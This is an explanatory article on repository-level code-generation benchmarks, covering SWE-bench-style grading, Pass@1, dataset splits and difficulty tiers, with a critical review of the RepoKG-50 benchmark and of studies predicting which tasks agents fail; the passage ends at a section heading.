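# Benchmarks for repository-level code generation: what difficulty ratings, repository splits and held-out repositories let a score show

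## What is a repository-level code benchmark, and how is a score produced?

A repository-level code benchmark is a collection of programming tasks, drawn from real software projects, that measures how well a language model writes or changes code. A repository is the full set of files, tests and change history of one project. Each task combines a repository at a fixed point in its history, an instruction, and a way to grade the answer. Usually a program grades the answer by running tests on the model's code and recording which ones pass. The benchmark can test a language model that answers once, or an agent, which is a model that works in a loop with tools for searching files, editing them and running commands.

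Older code benchmarks did not use repositories. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best known of them, HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem requires a single function that matches a short description, and an average of 7.7 tests check the result. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems on the first try. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports success rates above 95%, which leave little room to distinguish strong models. HumanEval also doesn't test changing code that other people wrote, which is a large part of a programmer's work.

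### One task from start to finish

Suppose a Python package calculates shipping prices for parcels. The file `rates.py` contains a function `quote`, which takes a weight and a destination and returns a price. The file `errors.py` defines the package's own error type, `ShippingError`. The file `units.py` converts weights to grams, the unit used throughout the package.

The task starts from a commit, a saved state of the repository with its own identifier, so every model begins with the same files. The instruction is "Quotes for parcels heavier than 30 kg should raise a ShippingError." The model outputs a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove.

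The benchmark's builders use the package maintainers' original change as the reference solution. The maintainers also added a test that requests a quote for a 31 kg parcel and passes only if `quote` raises the error. The builders run the tests before and after applying the reference solution. The new test fails before and passes after, which makes it a "fail-to-pass" test. Four older tests, which check prices for ordinary parcels, pass both times and become "pass-to-pass" tests.

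Suppose the model adds a line that raises the error whenever the weight exceeds 30. The new test passes, since 31,000 grams is more than 30. But the four older tests fail, because the function now rejects anything over 30 grams. The benchmark counts the task as unsolved and gives no partial credit. A model that had read `units.py` and set the limit to 30,000 would have passed all five tests and solved the task.

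*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this kind of grading with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. Its grading program resets the repository to the starting commit, installs it, adds the maintainers' tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. A patch that will not apply, even after an automatic repair, scores zero. A test missing from the log counts as failed. The typical task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check existing behaviour fairly thoroughly, but only one fail-to-pass test, so the result for the requested change often depends on a single test.

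Tests can also depend on the names of new functions. If the maintainers' test calls a helper function that the reference solution introduced, a model has no way to infer that function's name. Jimenez and colleagues discard candidate tasks if running the tests before applying the reference solution produces this kind of error. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder set of 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, lists the expected class and function names in the task description where they matter. People also checked its tests, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) still estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

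### Why code inside a repository is different

The faulty parcel patch would look fine in a stand-alone exercise. It fails because of a convention in another file. That file is part of the task's required context, which is the code outside the edited place that a solver must know to write a correct solution. Required context also includes the paths where imported names are defined, the types each function accepts, and the calls that other files make to the edited code. For example, other files may call `quote`, and a model that adds a required third argument to it would break those calls.

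*SemanticForge* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into two groups. The first is code that conflicts with the structure around it because of wrong types or arguments, undefined names or bad imports. The second is code that compiles but does the wrong thing. The grams mistake belongs in the second group, although its cause also lies in another file, so the grouping describes how code fails better than it describes the cause.

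Most functions in real repositories use other code from the same project. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a count across 500 repositories in which only 27% of functions did not. A comparison in *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much it helps a model to see that code. Given only the task prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote 48.8% of 2,324 repository functions correctly. With RepoCoder, a retriever that searches the repository and adds related code to the prompt, it wrote 71.7% correctly. With AlignCoder, a more elaborate retriever, it wrote only 50.3% correctly.

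So the choice of context matters a lot, and supplying more can hurt. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens (word fragments). The search found more of the files that needed editing, but the share of tasks Claude 2 solved fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. That is a drop from about 45 tasks to 28, for a model that is long out of date, so I would not rely on its size.

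### The main forms of task

The smallest task is completing a single line. In *RepoBench*, Liu, Xu and McAuley (2023) remove a line of Python or Java that uses something from another file. The model has to predict the missing line from the preceding lines and snippets from the files that the code imports. In the hardest setting, the missing line is the first in its file to use the imported item, so the model has no earlier use to copy.

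Liang and colleagues built RepoCod from 980 whole functions in 11 Python projects. For each task, they delete the function's body but keep the developers' description, and the model writes a new body. They find the relevant tests by replacing the function with a deliberate failure and checking which tests switch from pass to fail. This cuts the average from 17,974 tests per task to 313. Of the tasks, 50.8% need code from other files and 31.1% need nothing from the repository, so a RepoCod score partly measures stand-alone programming.

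SWE-bench tasks are issues, the bug reports and feature requests that users post on a project's GitHub page. The model gets the text of the issue and the whole repository, but isn't told where to make changes. The average repository has about 3,000 non-test files, while the average reference solution edits 33 lines in one or two files. Finding those lines is a substantial part of the task.

In the largest form of the task, the model writes an entire repository. *RPG* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces RepoCraft, a benchmark built from six well-known Python projects. The model receives a description of the project under a changed name (scikit-learn becomes "MLKit-Py") and no starting code. Because the model chooses its own names and structure, the original tests have to be adapted to its code. For each of 1,052 tasks, a language model locates the matching function in the generated repository,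 votes on whether it fits the description, then adapts the original test and runs it. The original human-written projects pass only 81.0% of the tests under this procedure, so a RepoCraft score of 70% is 11 points below the practical ceiling.

Scores from different task forms are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues come nearest to a fair comparison because they drew all their tasks from the same 58 repositories. Their best scores were 71.7% for single functions, 76.7% for single files and 31.0% for whole repositories. Whole repositories are clearly harder. The small gap between functions and files is weaker evidence of a difference in difficulty, because the top function score came from a retriever and the top file score from an agent.

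### From verdicts to a score

The usual measure for line completion is exact match, which is the share of tasks in which the model's line is identical to the original. It takes little compute because no code has to run, but it can reject correct answers. For example, `total = price * count` and `total = count * price` do the same job, but only one of them can match. RepoBench adds edit similarity, which gives partial credit for nearly identical text, though a line that differs from the original by one character can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues objected more generally in 2021 that a correct program can take many forms, and that comparison with one reference solution recognises few of them. When they scored Codex's answers by textual similarity to the reference, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

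Where tests can run, the standard measure is Pass@1, the share of tasks solved when one attempt per task counts. It is the simplest case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by drawing n attempts per task, counting the c correct ones and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so a model with 3 correct attempts out of 10 has a Pass@1 of 0.3 on that task. Its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The value of k therefore has to stand next to any score. Codex went from 28.8% to 70.2% on HumanEval when it had 100 attempts at each problem instead of one. Repository-level benchmarks often allow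 a single attempt, because each one is expensive, and then Pass@1 is just the number of solved tasks divided by the number of tasks. In SWE-bench and its successors the same quantity goes by the name "resolve rate".

Pass@1 is strict, and results look much better when reported as the average share of tests passed. In the trials by Yang and colleagues, the agent Claude Code wrote whole repositories from a description. Those that built successfully passed 91.0% of their tests on average, but only 22.4% of all the repositories built and passed every test. Some newer benchmarks replace the single pass-or-fail result with a list of weighted criteria. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution scores zero if it fails a blocking criterion and otherwise gets a weighted total. The company reported 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is not a Pass@1 score.

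### Two uses of a benchmark

Researchers who train a system usually divide their data into three sets. They fit the system to the training set. They use the validation set to make decisions such as which settings to keep and when to stop training. They use the test set for the final score, which works only if nobody has trained or tuned the system on that set.

Many repository-level benchmarks aren't divided into training and test tasks, because their purpose is to compare finished models. Deng and colleagues, for example, ran already released models on SWE-Bench Pro and trained nothing. Every task in such a comparison is a test task. Labelling half of the tasks "training" and leaving them unused would not change the models' answers to the other half. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and code, can distort the comparison. Much of that material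 is public, so it may include the repository or even the reference solution. This is called contamination, and it was one of the reasons that OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gave for dropping a widely used subset of SWE-bench.

The other use is to test a method that researchers train on part of the benchmark itself. Zhang and colleagues did this in SemanticForge, where they trained a component that picks out which parts of a repository the code-writing model gets to see. Here the split directly affects what the score means. Suppose the parcel package supplies ten tasks, and six of them are in the training set. The trained component can learn from those six that weights are in grams and that errors live in `errors.py`, and both facts help with the other four. A good score on those four shows that the method works on a project it has trained on. It leaves open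 how the method would do on a project it has never met. (Contamination remains possible as well, since the code-writing model had its own pretraining.)

Both uses can appear in the same table of results. Jimenez and colleagues compared finished models such as Claude 2 with SWE-Llama, which they had trained on issues and their fixes. They collected 19,000 such pairs from 37 repositories outside the benchmark's 12, and trained on the roughly 10,000 that were short enough. Liu and colleagues instead separate RepoBench's training and test data by date. The optional training data ends in March 2022, and the test data comes from repositories created after 9 February 2023.

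Four design choices strongly affect what conclusions a score on such a benchmark can support. RepoKG-50, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues built for SemanticForge, uses all four.

- **Difficulty tiers** attach a label such as easy, medium or hard to each task, so that researchers can report a separate score for each level.
- **A stratified split** gives each repository the same share of the training, validation and test sets, which means that all three sets draw on the same repositories.
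- **Held-out repositories** contribute no tasks to training or tuning, and the leave-one-cluster-out procedure extends this to whole groups of similar repositories, testing on each group in turn after training on the others.
- **A frozen base model** is a code-writing model whose weights (the numbers that it learned in training) stay unchanged while researchers train or swap a component around it, with the aim of crediting any gain to that component.

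## How was RepoKG-50 built, and what did it report?

Zhang and colleagues published SemanticForge and RepoKG-50 together in November 2025. SemanticForge is a system for writing code inside an existing Python repository, and RepoKG-50 is a set of 4,250 tasks from 50 repositories. The team used RepoKG-50 to train part of SemanticForge and then to measure its performance. The same people therefore chose the tasks, built the system and ran the competing systems. This is common for a new method, but the choice of tasks can favour a system without anyone intending it.

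### What SemanticForge does

SemanticForge starts by building a knowledge graph of the repository, a database with an entry for every function, class, variable, file and test, and links that record, for example, which function calls which. Some links come from analysing the code and others from running the repository's tests, because Python code alone doesn't always show which function a call will reach. When an instruction arrives, a small language model called the query planner turns it into a database query, which retrieves the part of the graph that looks relevant. The code-writing model, Code-Llama-34B, uses the instruction and this extract to write a patch token by token. It keeps up to five partial versions at once, and a constraint checker discards any version that breaks a rule from the graph, such as a call with the wrong number of arguments. The checker uses an SMT solver, a program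 that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Another component updates the graph when the repository changes.

For the parcel task, a good query would return `quote`, the definition of `ShippingError` and the conversion to grams in `units.py`. The constraint checker could then block a patch that passed too many arguments to `ShippingError`. It would not block a limit of 30 in place of 30,000, since both are valid numbers. The model can avoid that mistake only by using the retrieved context.

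Nobody knows the ideal query for a given task, so Zhang and colleagues train the planner by trial and error, with a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE. The planner proposes a query, Code-Llama-34B writes code from the resulting extract, and the planner receives the reward

R = 1.0 × R_test + 0.3 × R_type − 0.001 × |G|.

Here R_test is a score from 0 to 1 for functional correctness, R_type is a score from 0 to 1 for type errors, and |G| is the size of the extract. An extra 100 items of context lower the reward by 0.1, which discourages the planner from retrieving everything. The paper defines R_type as a measure of violations, but adding such a measure would reward errors, so presumably the score rises as violations fall. Before this stage, the planner is trained on synthetic pairs of instructions and queries. The paper reports 10,000 pairs in one place and 10,000 per repository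 in another.

### The repositories and the tasks

To qualify for RepoKG-50, a Python repository on GitHub needed between 10,000 and 500,000 lines of code, more than 100 commits in the past year, and tests that cover more than 80% of the code. It also needed documentation and a clear architecture. The team looked for a range of domains, including web frameworks, data processing, machine learning and system utilities. The chosen projects average 2,847 GitHub stars, and all have open-source licences. A supplementary table lists them.

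These rules select for well-tested, well-documented projects, which suit SemanticForge. Its graph depends partly on what happens when the tests run, so a repository with few tests gives it less information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A score on RepoKG-50 is therefore weak evidence about performance on the badly tested, half-documented code that many programmers work with.

The tasks come from three sources. For 1,247 of them, the team picked changes that touched several files from the repositories' histories, using the commit message as the instruction and the change as the reference solution. These tasks are authentic, but developers write commit messages after they have solved the problem. A message such as "compare weight with 30,000 g in quote" would give away the answer to the parcel task, while "fix weight limit" would leave out most of what a model needs.

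A program generated another 2,156 tasks, just over half of the total. They include adding an endpoint with authentication, moving shared code into a common function, fixing a logic error without changing an interface, and adding a feature that spans several modules. Twelve experienced developers wrote the remaining 847.

The generated tasks may favor SemanticForge, because Zhang and colleagues designed the generator to produce instructions that require specific kinds of repository knowledge, which SemanticForge is designed to supply. Its lead could well be smaller on changes that arose in ordinary development. Separate scores for the three task origins would help settle this, but the results tables don't include them.

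A solution to a RepoKG-50 task counts as correct if it passes "all test cases", but the dataset's published description doesn't explain where those tests come from. For each task, it lists an instruction, a reference solution, notes on the repository knowledge required, a difficulty rating and likely errors, but no tests for the requested change. If the test cases were only the repository's existing tests, a patch that changed nothing could pass. SWE-bench avoids this problem with its fail-to-pass tests. RepoKG-50 may have such tests too, but the description doesn't establish that. It also doesn't state whether the team kept the grading tests out of the knowledge graph, which includes tests and records of running them.

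RepoKG-50 divides its tasks into three difficulty tiers. Beginner tasks (35% of the total) change a single file, intermediate tasks (45%) change several files with local dependencies, and advanced tasks (20%) involve complex architectural changes. Every task from the commit histories changes several files, so the roughly 1,490 beginner tasks must all come from the generator and the twelve developers. The paper reports no scores by tier, and a comparison between tiers would reflect the tasks' origin as well as their difficulty.

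### The split, the groups and the frozen model

The team divided the tasks at random within each repository and difficulty level, so that all three sets have about the same mix.

| Set | Tasks | Average per repository | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,550 | 51 | Training the query planner |
| Validation | 850 | 17 | Choosing settings and deciding when to stop training |
| Test | 850 | 17 | Final scores |

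If tasks were spread evenly, a repository's 17 test tasks would include about six beginner, eight intermediate and three advanced ones. The planner would already have trained on 51 other tasks from the same repository, so the main RepoKG-50 score measures performance on new tasks in repositories the planner has seen.

For evidence about unfamiliar repositories, Zhang and colleagues sorted the 50 projects into five groups by architecture:

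- web frameworks, which separate data, display and control logic
- data-processing pipelines in a functional style
- object-oriented libraries with hierarchies of classes
- scientific computing packages
- system utilities in a procedural style

They then ran the leave-one-cluster-out procedure on the planner. Pass@1 was 4.3 points lower on average than with training inside the group.

Code-Llama-34B stayed frozen throughout, and the training tasks were used to update only the planner, a 770-million-parameter version of the language model Flan-T5. SemanticForge and the plain base model it is compared with are therefore supposed to use the same model to write code.

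### The headline results

SemanticForge reached a Pass@1 of 49.8% on the 850 test tasks, or about 423 tasks. Code-Llama-34B with ordinary retrieval reached 34.2%, about 291 tasks. For that retrieval, BM25 keyword search picked the ten functions or classes most similar to the instruction, and the model received up to 4,096 tokens of them. The best competitor, CodePlan, reached 42.3%, about 360 tasks. It has GPT-3.5 break a task into at most five smaller ones, which Code-Llama-34B then carries out.

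The full system, with its graph, planner, checker and graph updates, scored 15.6 percentage points higher than the base model. Removing any one of these components, or just the part of the graph that comes from running tests, lowered the score by 4.1 to 8.9 points.

The 34.2% is surprisingly high. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) also tested Code-Llama-34B with BM25 retrieval in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?*, an early version of the RepoCod paper, and it solved 12.35% of their tasks. Many of RepoCod's functions need nothing else from the project, while 65% of RepoKG-50's tasks go beyond single-file changes, so RepoKG-50 ought to be harder. But RepoCod runs hundreds of tests per task, so stricter grading may explain part of the gap. RepoKG-50's generated tasks may also be easier than their tier labels suggest. Choosing between these explanations would require examining the tasks.

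Code Llama dates from 2023, several model generations ago. We can therefore learn very little from the RepoKG-50 results about what current models can do in a repository, and the 49.8% figure doesn't show how hard the tasks would be for them. The benchmark is useful as an example of a protocol because it combines all four design choices in one experiment.

### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile, starting with the size of the base model. Zhang and colleagues ran it in bfloat16, which uses 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. At that precision, 34 billion weights take up 68 GB, but the paper's memory breakdown lists 11.2 GB for model weights. The experiments used GPUs with 40 GB each, so the full model would not have fitted on one of them. To fit into 11.2 GB, the weights would have to average about 2.6 bits each, or there could be only 5.6 billion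 of them at 16 bits.

Perhaps the team compressed the model heavily without mentioning it, ran a smaller one, or misreported the memory. Comparing SemanticForge with its base model could still be fair if both used the same weights. But the scores might not come from Code-Llama-34B as described, which would also weaken the comparison with RepoCod.

The size of the repositories raises a milder problem. The 50 projects total 1.2 million lines, an average of 24,000, although the selection rules allow up to 500,000 each. This is possible if nearly all of them are small. Fifty repositories at the minimum of 10,000 lines would total 500,000, leaving 700,000. Each repository of 200,000 lines would use 190,000 of that remainder, so at most three can be that size or larger.

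Zhang and colleagues report that Pass@1 stayed between 48.2% and 51.4% for repositories from 10,000 to 500,000 lines, and conclude that quality holds up as projects grow. But the evidence above 200,000 lines can come from at most three repositories, which would supply about 51 tasks in total if each had an average share of the test set.

The check on the competing systems doesn't work either. The team reimplemented several competitors and compared their scores with published ones to show that its versions were faithful. Its CodePlan scored 42.3% against a published 39.1%, and its RepoCoder scored 38.9% against 37.2%. But the team's scores are on RepoKG-50, which didn't exist when the original papers came out in 2023. The published scores must come from other tasks, so the similar percentages are no evidence that the new versions work as well as the originals. The 7.5-point lead over CodePlan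 is therefore less secure than the lead over the base model, which didn't need to be reimplemented.

### Release and reception

Zhang and colleagues promised to publish RepoKG-50 on GitHub once a journal or conference accepted the paper. The release, about 15 GB, was to include all the tasks and reference solutions, the knowledge graphs, the evaluation scripts and the baseline code. The paper's conclusion already refers to an open-source release. Its online listing names a journal, *INNO-PRESS: Journal of Emerging Applied AI*, so the paper appears to have been accepted in 2025. But web searches in early December 2026 found neither the promised GitHub page nor a copy of the dataset elsewhere. An unindexed copy could exist, but the benchmark seems to be unavailable in practice.

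The same searches found no reproduction of the results by another group and no published criticism. Two of the paper's co-authors carried out the "independent reproduction" it mentions. Running the experiment on separate machines can reveal a faulty installation, but it is much less likely to reveal a problem with the tasks or the grading, because the co-authors would have used the same ones.

The only paper found that cites SemanticForge, *Codebase-Memory* (Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues, March 2026), describes it in one sentence on related work and doesn't test it. The paper's own system also builds a knowledge graph of a repository, which a model can query to answer questions about the code. Across 31 repositories, this system scored 83% for answer quality and used a tenth as many tokens as an agent that searched and read the files directly, which scored 92%. These results don't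 contradict those on RepoKG-50, because answering questions is a different task from writing patches. They suggest that a graph may provide context using fewer tokens than reading files, but not better context. None of SemanticForge's nine competitors was a file-reading agent of this kind.

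## What does a difficulty tier measure, and does it predict failure?

Zhang and colleagues write that RepoKG-50's beginner, intermediate and advanced tiers reflect context size and constraints, but they define each tier by the scope of the edit. The two descriptions can give the same task different ratings. The parcel fix changes only `rates.py`, which would make it a beginner task by edit scope, but a model that hasn't read `units.py` will probably get it wrong.

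This confusion extends well beyond RepoKG-50. Researchers use "difficulty" for at least six different quantities, and a label based on one may predict the others poorly.

### Six quantities called difficulty

Repository size is the simplest to measure. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sorts 61 Python repositories into four levels by lines of code: under 500, 500 to 1,000, 1,000 to 2,000, and 2,000 or more. The model writes the whole repository from a description and design diagrams, so a larger repository also means more code to write. When a task edits an existing project, the amount of code to write doesn't depend on the repository's size. The parcel fix takes a line or two whether the package has 2,000 lines or 200,000, although the right place to make it is harder to find in the larger one.

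Context supplied is the amount of information about the repository that the model receives. It is part of the test set-up and can change while the task stays the same. When Li and colleagues kept the same level labels but withheld the diagrams that describe each class, models that wrote one file at a time passed an average of 6.1% of tests on level 3 repositories, down from 23.9%.

Required context is what the solver has to know, whether or not anyone supplies it. RepoCod groups functions into three levels by required context: those that need nothing else from the project, those that need code only from the same file (18.1% of the total), and those that need code from other files. The parcel task would belong in the last group.

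A difficulty tier can describe the size and scatter of the edit, meaning how many lines change, in how many files, and how far apart the changes are. RepoKG-50 describes its tiers this way. Benchmark builders usually measure the edit from the reference solution, but another correct solution might need a smaller change.

A difficulty tier can measure human time, or how long a person would need for the task. For SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in 2024, professional developers estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer, in bands from under 15 minutes to over four hours. They based the estimates on reading the tasks and didn't time anyone.

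The last quantity is the observed failure rate, the share of agents or attempts that fail on a task. It is the most direct measure but also the most expensive, because it requires running the agents. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, put the average cost of running one agent through SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. The other five are much cheaper, so it would be useful if they predicted failure.

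Some benchmarks combine several quantities in one label. *RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has models write complete web services from a requirements document, and rates each service's difficulty from 2 to 10. Lines of code make up 25% of the rating and the amount of branching 30%. The number of files, the number of web addresses the service responds to, and the number of functions and classes make up 15% each. A service rated below 4.5 is easy, and one rated 7 or above is hard.

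### Do labels based on size and scope predict failure?

The results from RealBench are mixed. Li and colleagues tested six models with three strategies for writing a repository: all at once, file by file, and file by file with related files added to the prompt. The table gives the average share of tests passed.

| Strategy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole repository at once | 25.5% | 7.3% | 16.4% | 5.8% |
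| File by file | 21.8% | 6.3% | 23.9% | 13.4% |
| File by file with related files | 21.8% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% |

The models did better on level 3 than on level 2 with every strategy, and when writing file by file they did best on level 3. If the levels measured difficulty, scores would fall with each higher level. The paper's introduction reports a drop from over 40% on the smallest repositories to under 15% on the largest, but only one model, DeepSeek-V3, scored above 40% at level 1.

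Part of the explanation may be how the code is arranged. Level 2 repositories are shorter than level 3 repositories, but their code is spread across more files (6.2 on average, compared with 3.6) and more of their functions and methods depend on other code (63%, compared with 55%). This can't be the full explanation, because level 4 repositories have even more files and dependencies, and the models did better on them than on level 2 when writing file by file. With only 10 to 20 repositories per level, a few unusual projects could also produce such a pattern.

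RepoGenesis's combined rating predicted failure better. With GPT-5.1, the agent framework Qwen-Agent scored 25.0% on easy Python services, 14.9% on medium ones and 4.9% on hard ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 26.5%, 16.9% and 6.5%. Three other frameworks scored lower on easy services and showed the same decline with both models. However, RepoGenesis has only six easy services, all in Python, and most of the hard ones come from specifications that Peng and colleagues wrote themselves, so the rating overlaps with the origin of the tasks. The scores also can't be shares of services solved, although the paper calls them Pass@1, because six easy services over five runs make 30 attempts, and 25% of 30 is 7.5. The scores may be shares of tests passed.

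Agents also fail more often on tasks that need larger edits. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) contains 48 tasks from seven Python projects. In each task, an agent has to make all the changes between one release and the next. The average reference solution edits 610 lines in 21 files, compared with 33 lines in one or two files for SWE-bench. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 11 of the 48 SWE-EVO tasks (22.9%). GPT-5.4, the best model tested on SWE-EVO, solved 12.

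Repository size can't explain that drop, because SWE-EVO's projects average 363 non-test files, compared with about 3,000 for SWE-bench's. The individual changes in a release needn't be harder than ordinary SWE-bench tasks, either. An agent that completes a single change 72.8% of the time would complete four independent changes 28% of the time and five 20% of the time, so requiring four or five average changes to all work would be enough to produce a score near 23%. SWE-EVO tasks also have much longer instructions and an average of 874 tests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of edit size.

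The same label can predict failure in one kind of task and not in another. *SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 coding agents on understanding how a repository changes over time, without asking them to write a fix. In one task, the agent reads a bug report and finds the commit that introduced the bug. In the other, it reads a request for a change and predicts which of the project's automated jobs the change would trigger. Each case has labels for scope (local, or across files and components) and number of reasoning steps (direct or staged). The scores below are for Claude Opus 4.8.

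| Task | Direct, local | Direct, cross-file | Staged, local | Staged, cross-file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the commit that caused a bug | 77.7% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 45.5% |
| Predict which jobs a change triggers | 81.1% | 78.5% | 56.3% | 58.0% |

When searching for the faulty commit, the model scored about 15 points lower on cases that crossed files, and all 15 agents did worse on such cases. When predicting jobs, it scored less than three points lower on direct cases that crossed files and slightly higher on staged ones. The number of reasoning steps made a large difference in both tasks. Labeling tasks only by how many files they involve would hide that difference. SWE-Time doesn't test code generation, so the sizes of these gaps may not apply to patches.

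### Which features of a task go with failure?

A more systematic approach is to measure many features of each task and check which ones predict the result. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) did this with 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories, mostly in Python. A single agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B running in the OpenHands scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), had attempted all of them, with an average of 4.8 attempts per task. It solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 17.7% on some, and 32.5% on none.

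Al-Haque and Johnson described each task with 54 numbers, of which 13 concern the reference patch, 14 the repository and 27 the wording of the instruction. They trained models on 36,615 of the tasks to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once, and tested them on the other 9,154. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

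| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| All 54 | 0.863 |
| Patch and repository | 0.861 |
| Patch only | 0.846 |
| Repository only | 0.839 |
| Instruction wording only | 0.599 |

The three most informative features were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate blocks of changed lines, and the distance between those blocks. Higher values of each were associated with failure. These features mostly measure how scattered the changes are, which supports the idea behind RepoKG-50's tiers, although not its particular boundaries. Wording added almost nothing overall but had some influence on borderline cases. A wording feature was one of the five largest influences for 70.3% of tasks with an average predicted chance of success, compared with 6.8% of the tasks with the worst predictions.

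The patch features come from the reference solution, which a benchmark builder has but a programmer with an open bug report doesn't. These results therefore help more with sorting benchmark tasks than with deciding whether to hand a new bug to an agent. Repository and wording features are available before a bug is fixed, and together they reached 0.839 without the patch features.

That figure may be too high, because Al-Haque and Johnson divided the data by task, so most repositories probably appear in both the training and the test data. A repository with the average number of tasks, 29, would have about 24 in training and six in the test. Tasks from one repository share the same or nearly the same file count, total size and folder depth, and together these 14 numbers nearly identify the repository. A predictor could learn that the agent usually fails in the project with 1,204 files and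 17 top-level folders, without learning anything about large projects in general.

The evidence on whether the models memorised repositories is mixed. Decision-tree methods reached an AUC of 0.863 with all the features, while logistic regression reached only 0.750. Memorisation would produce such a gap, because decision trees can single out one repository through a series of cut-offs and logistic regression can't easily do so. A real but nonlinear relationship would also produce it. However, larger values of the leading repository features consistently pushed predictions towards failure, which memorisation alone would give no reason to expect. Memorisation is less of a concern for the patch features because they differ between tasks in the same repository.

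A split that puts each repository entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report one. Without it, 0.839 is best read as a likely upper limit on how well repository size and layout would predict this agent's failures in an unfamiliar project.

How the agent works also matters. SemanticForge's Pass@1 barely varied with repository size, although the evidence from large projects was limited. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Al-Haque and Johnson's results, because SemanticForge gives its code-writing model a selected extract of the repository, while an OpenHands agent has to search the folders itself and may find a large repository harder to handle. Al-Haque and Johnson likewise warn that the importance of repository scale may reflect how their agent navigates.

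### Do different agents fail on the same tasks?

A tier label would have little general value if each agent failed on different tasks. In *DARE*, Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) tested whether this happens, using 125 agent configurations that had all attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They defined a task's difficulty as the share of agents that failed it. They then split the agents into two groups in four different ways and compared the two groups' difficulty rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

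| Groups compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models (12) and Anthropic models (9) | 0.808 |
| Agents with one common scaffold (41) and all others (84) | 0.914 |
| Earlier and later submissions | 0.921 |
| Weaker and stronger agents | 0.894 |

The groups largely agree on which tasks are harder. This agreement is between group averages, so two individual agents will probably agree less. Some of the agreement may also come from broken tasks, which look hard because nearly every agent fails them.

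The high correlation between earlier and later agents means the order of tasks stayed much the same while failure rates fell. Lee and colleagues cite reported scores on SWE-bench Verified that rose from 33.2% in 2024 to 80.9% by early 2026. A "hard" label from 2024 can therefore still identify the harder tasks, even though current agents solve most of them.

Lee and colleagues also tried to predict difficulty without running many agents on the new tasks. For each of 2,594 tasks, they computed 151 features from the issue text, repository, reference patch and tests. They divided the tasks into four sets, three from SWE-bench and one from SWE-bench-Live, a collection of more recent issues. They tested a predictor on each set in turn after training it on the other three. The rank correlation between predicted and observed difficulty was 0.62 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.57 and 0.54 for the other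 two SWE-bench sets, and 0.48 for SWE-bench-Live. Given two tasks with different failure rates, the predictor picked the harder one 68% to 74% of the time.

The SWE-bench-Live result comes closest to a test on unfamiliar projects, because the other three sets all draw on the same 12 repositories. It is also the lowest result, though still clearly better than chance.

The predicted failure rates were more reliable for ranking tasks than for estimating how often each task would be failed. When Lee and colleagues sorted SWE-bench Verified tasks into five bands by predicted failure rate, the median observed rate rose from 5.6% in the easiest band through 14.1%, 23.8% and 47.6% to 83.1% in the hardest. But observed rates overlapped between bands, and predictions for individual tasks were off by 25 percentage points on average. That was the largest error among the four sets, although SWE-bench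 Verified also had the most accurate ranking.

Features of the edit again mattered most. Their contribution to the prediction had a correlation of 0.41 with observed failure, compared with 0.05 for the issue text and 0.03 for the repository's structure and history. The low figure for the repository makes it a little more plausible that Al-Haque and Johnson's repository features worked partly by identifying which repository a task came from. The evidence is indirect, because DARE's repository features describe the surroundings and history of the edited code more than the size of the project, and most of its tasks come from only 12 repositories.

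Tasks in the same band can also be hard for different reasons. For each task, Lee and colleagues identified the group of features that raised its predicted difficulty the most. In 13 of the 17 bands that contained tasks, no single group had the largest effect on half or more of the band's tasks.

A small experiment used these diagnoses on nine difficult tasks. For three tasks, the predicted problem was finding the right code, for three it was making a complex change, and for three it was checking the result. An agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each task 25 times without help and 25 times with a tool for the predicted problem. A label such as "advanced" couldn't have guided the choice of tool. With the tools, the agent's success rate rose from 54.7% to 79.6%, and it improved on all nine tasks. The experiment didn't test mismatched tools, so tools chosen without the diagnosis might have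 helped just as much.

### Item response theory

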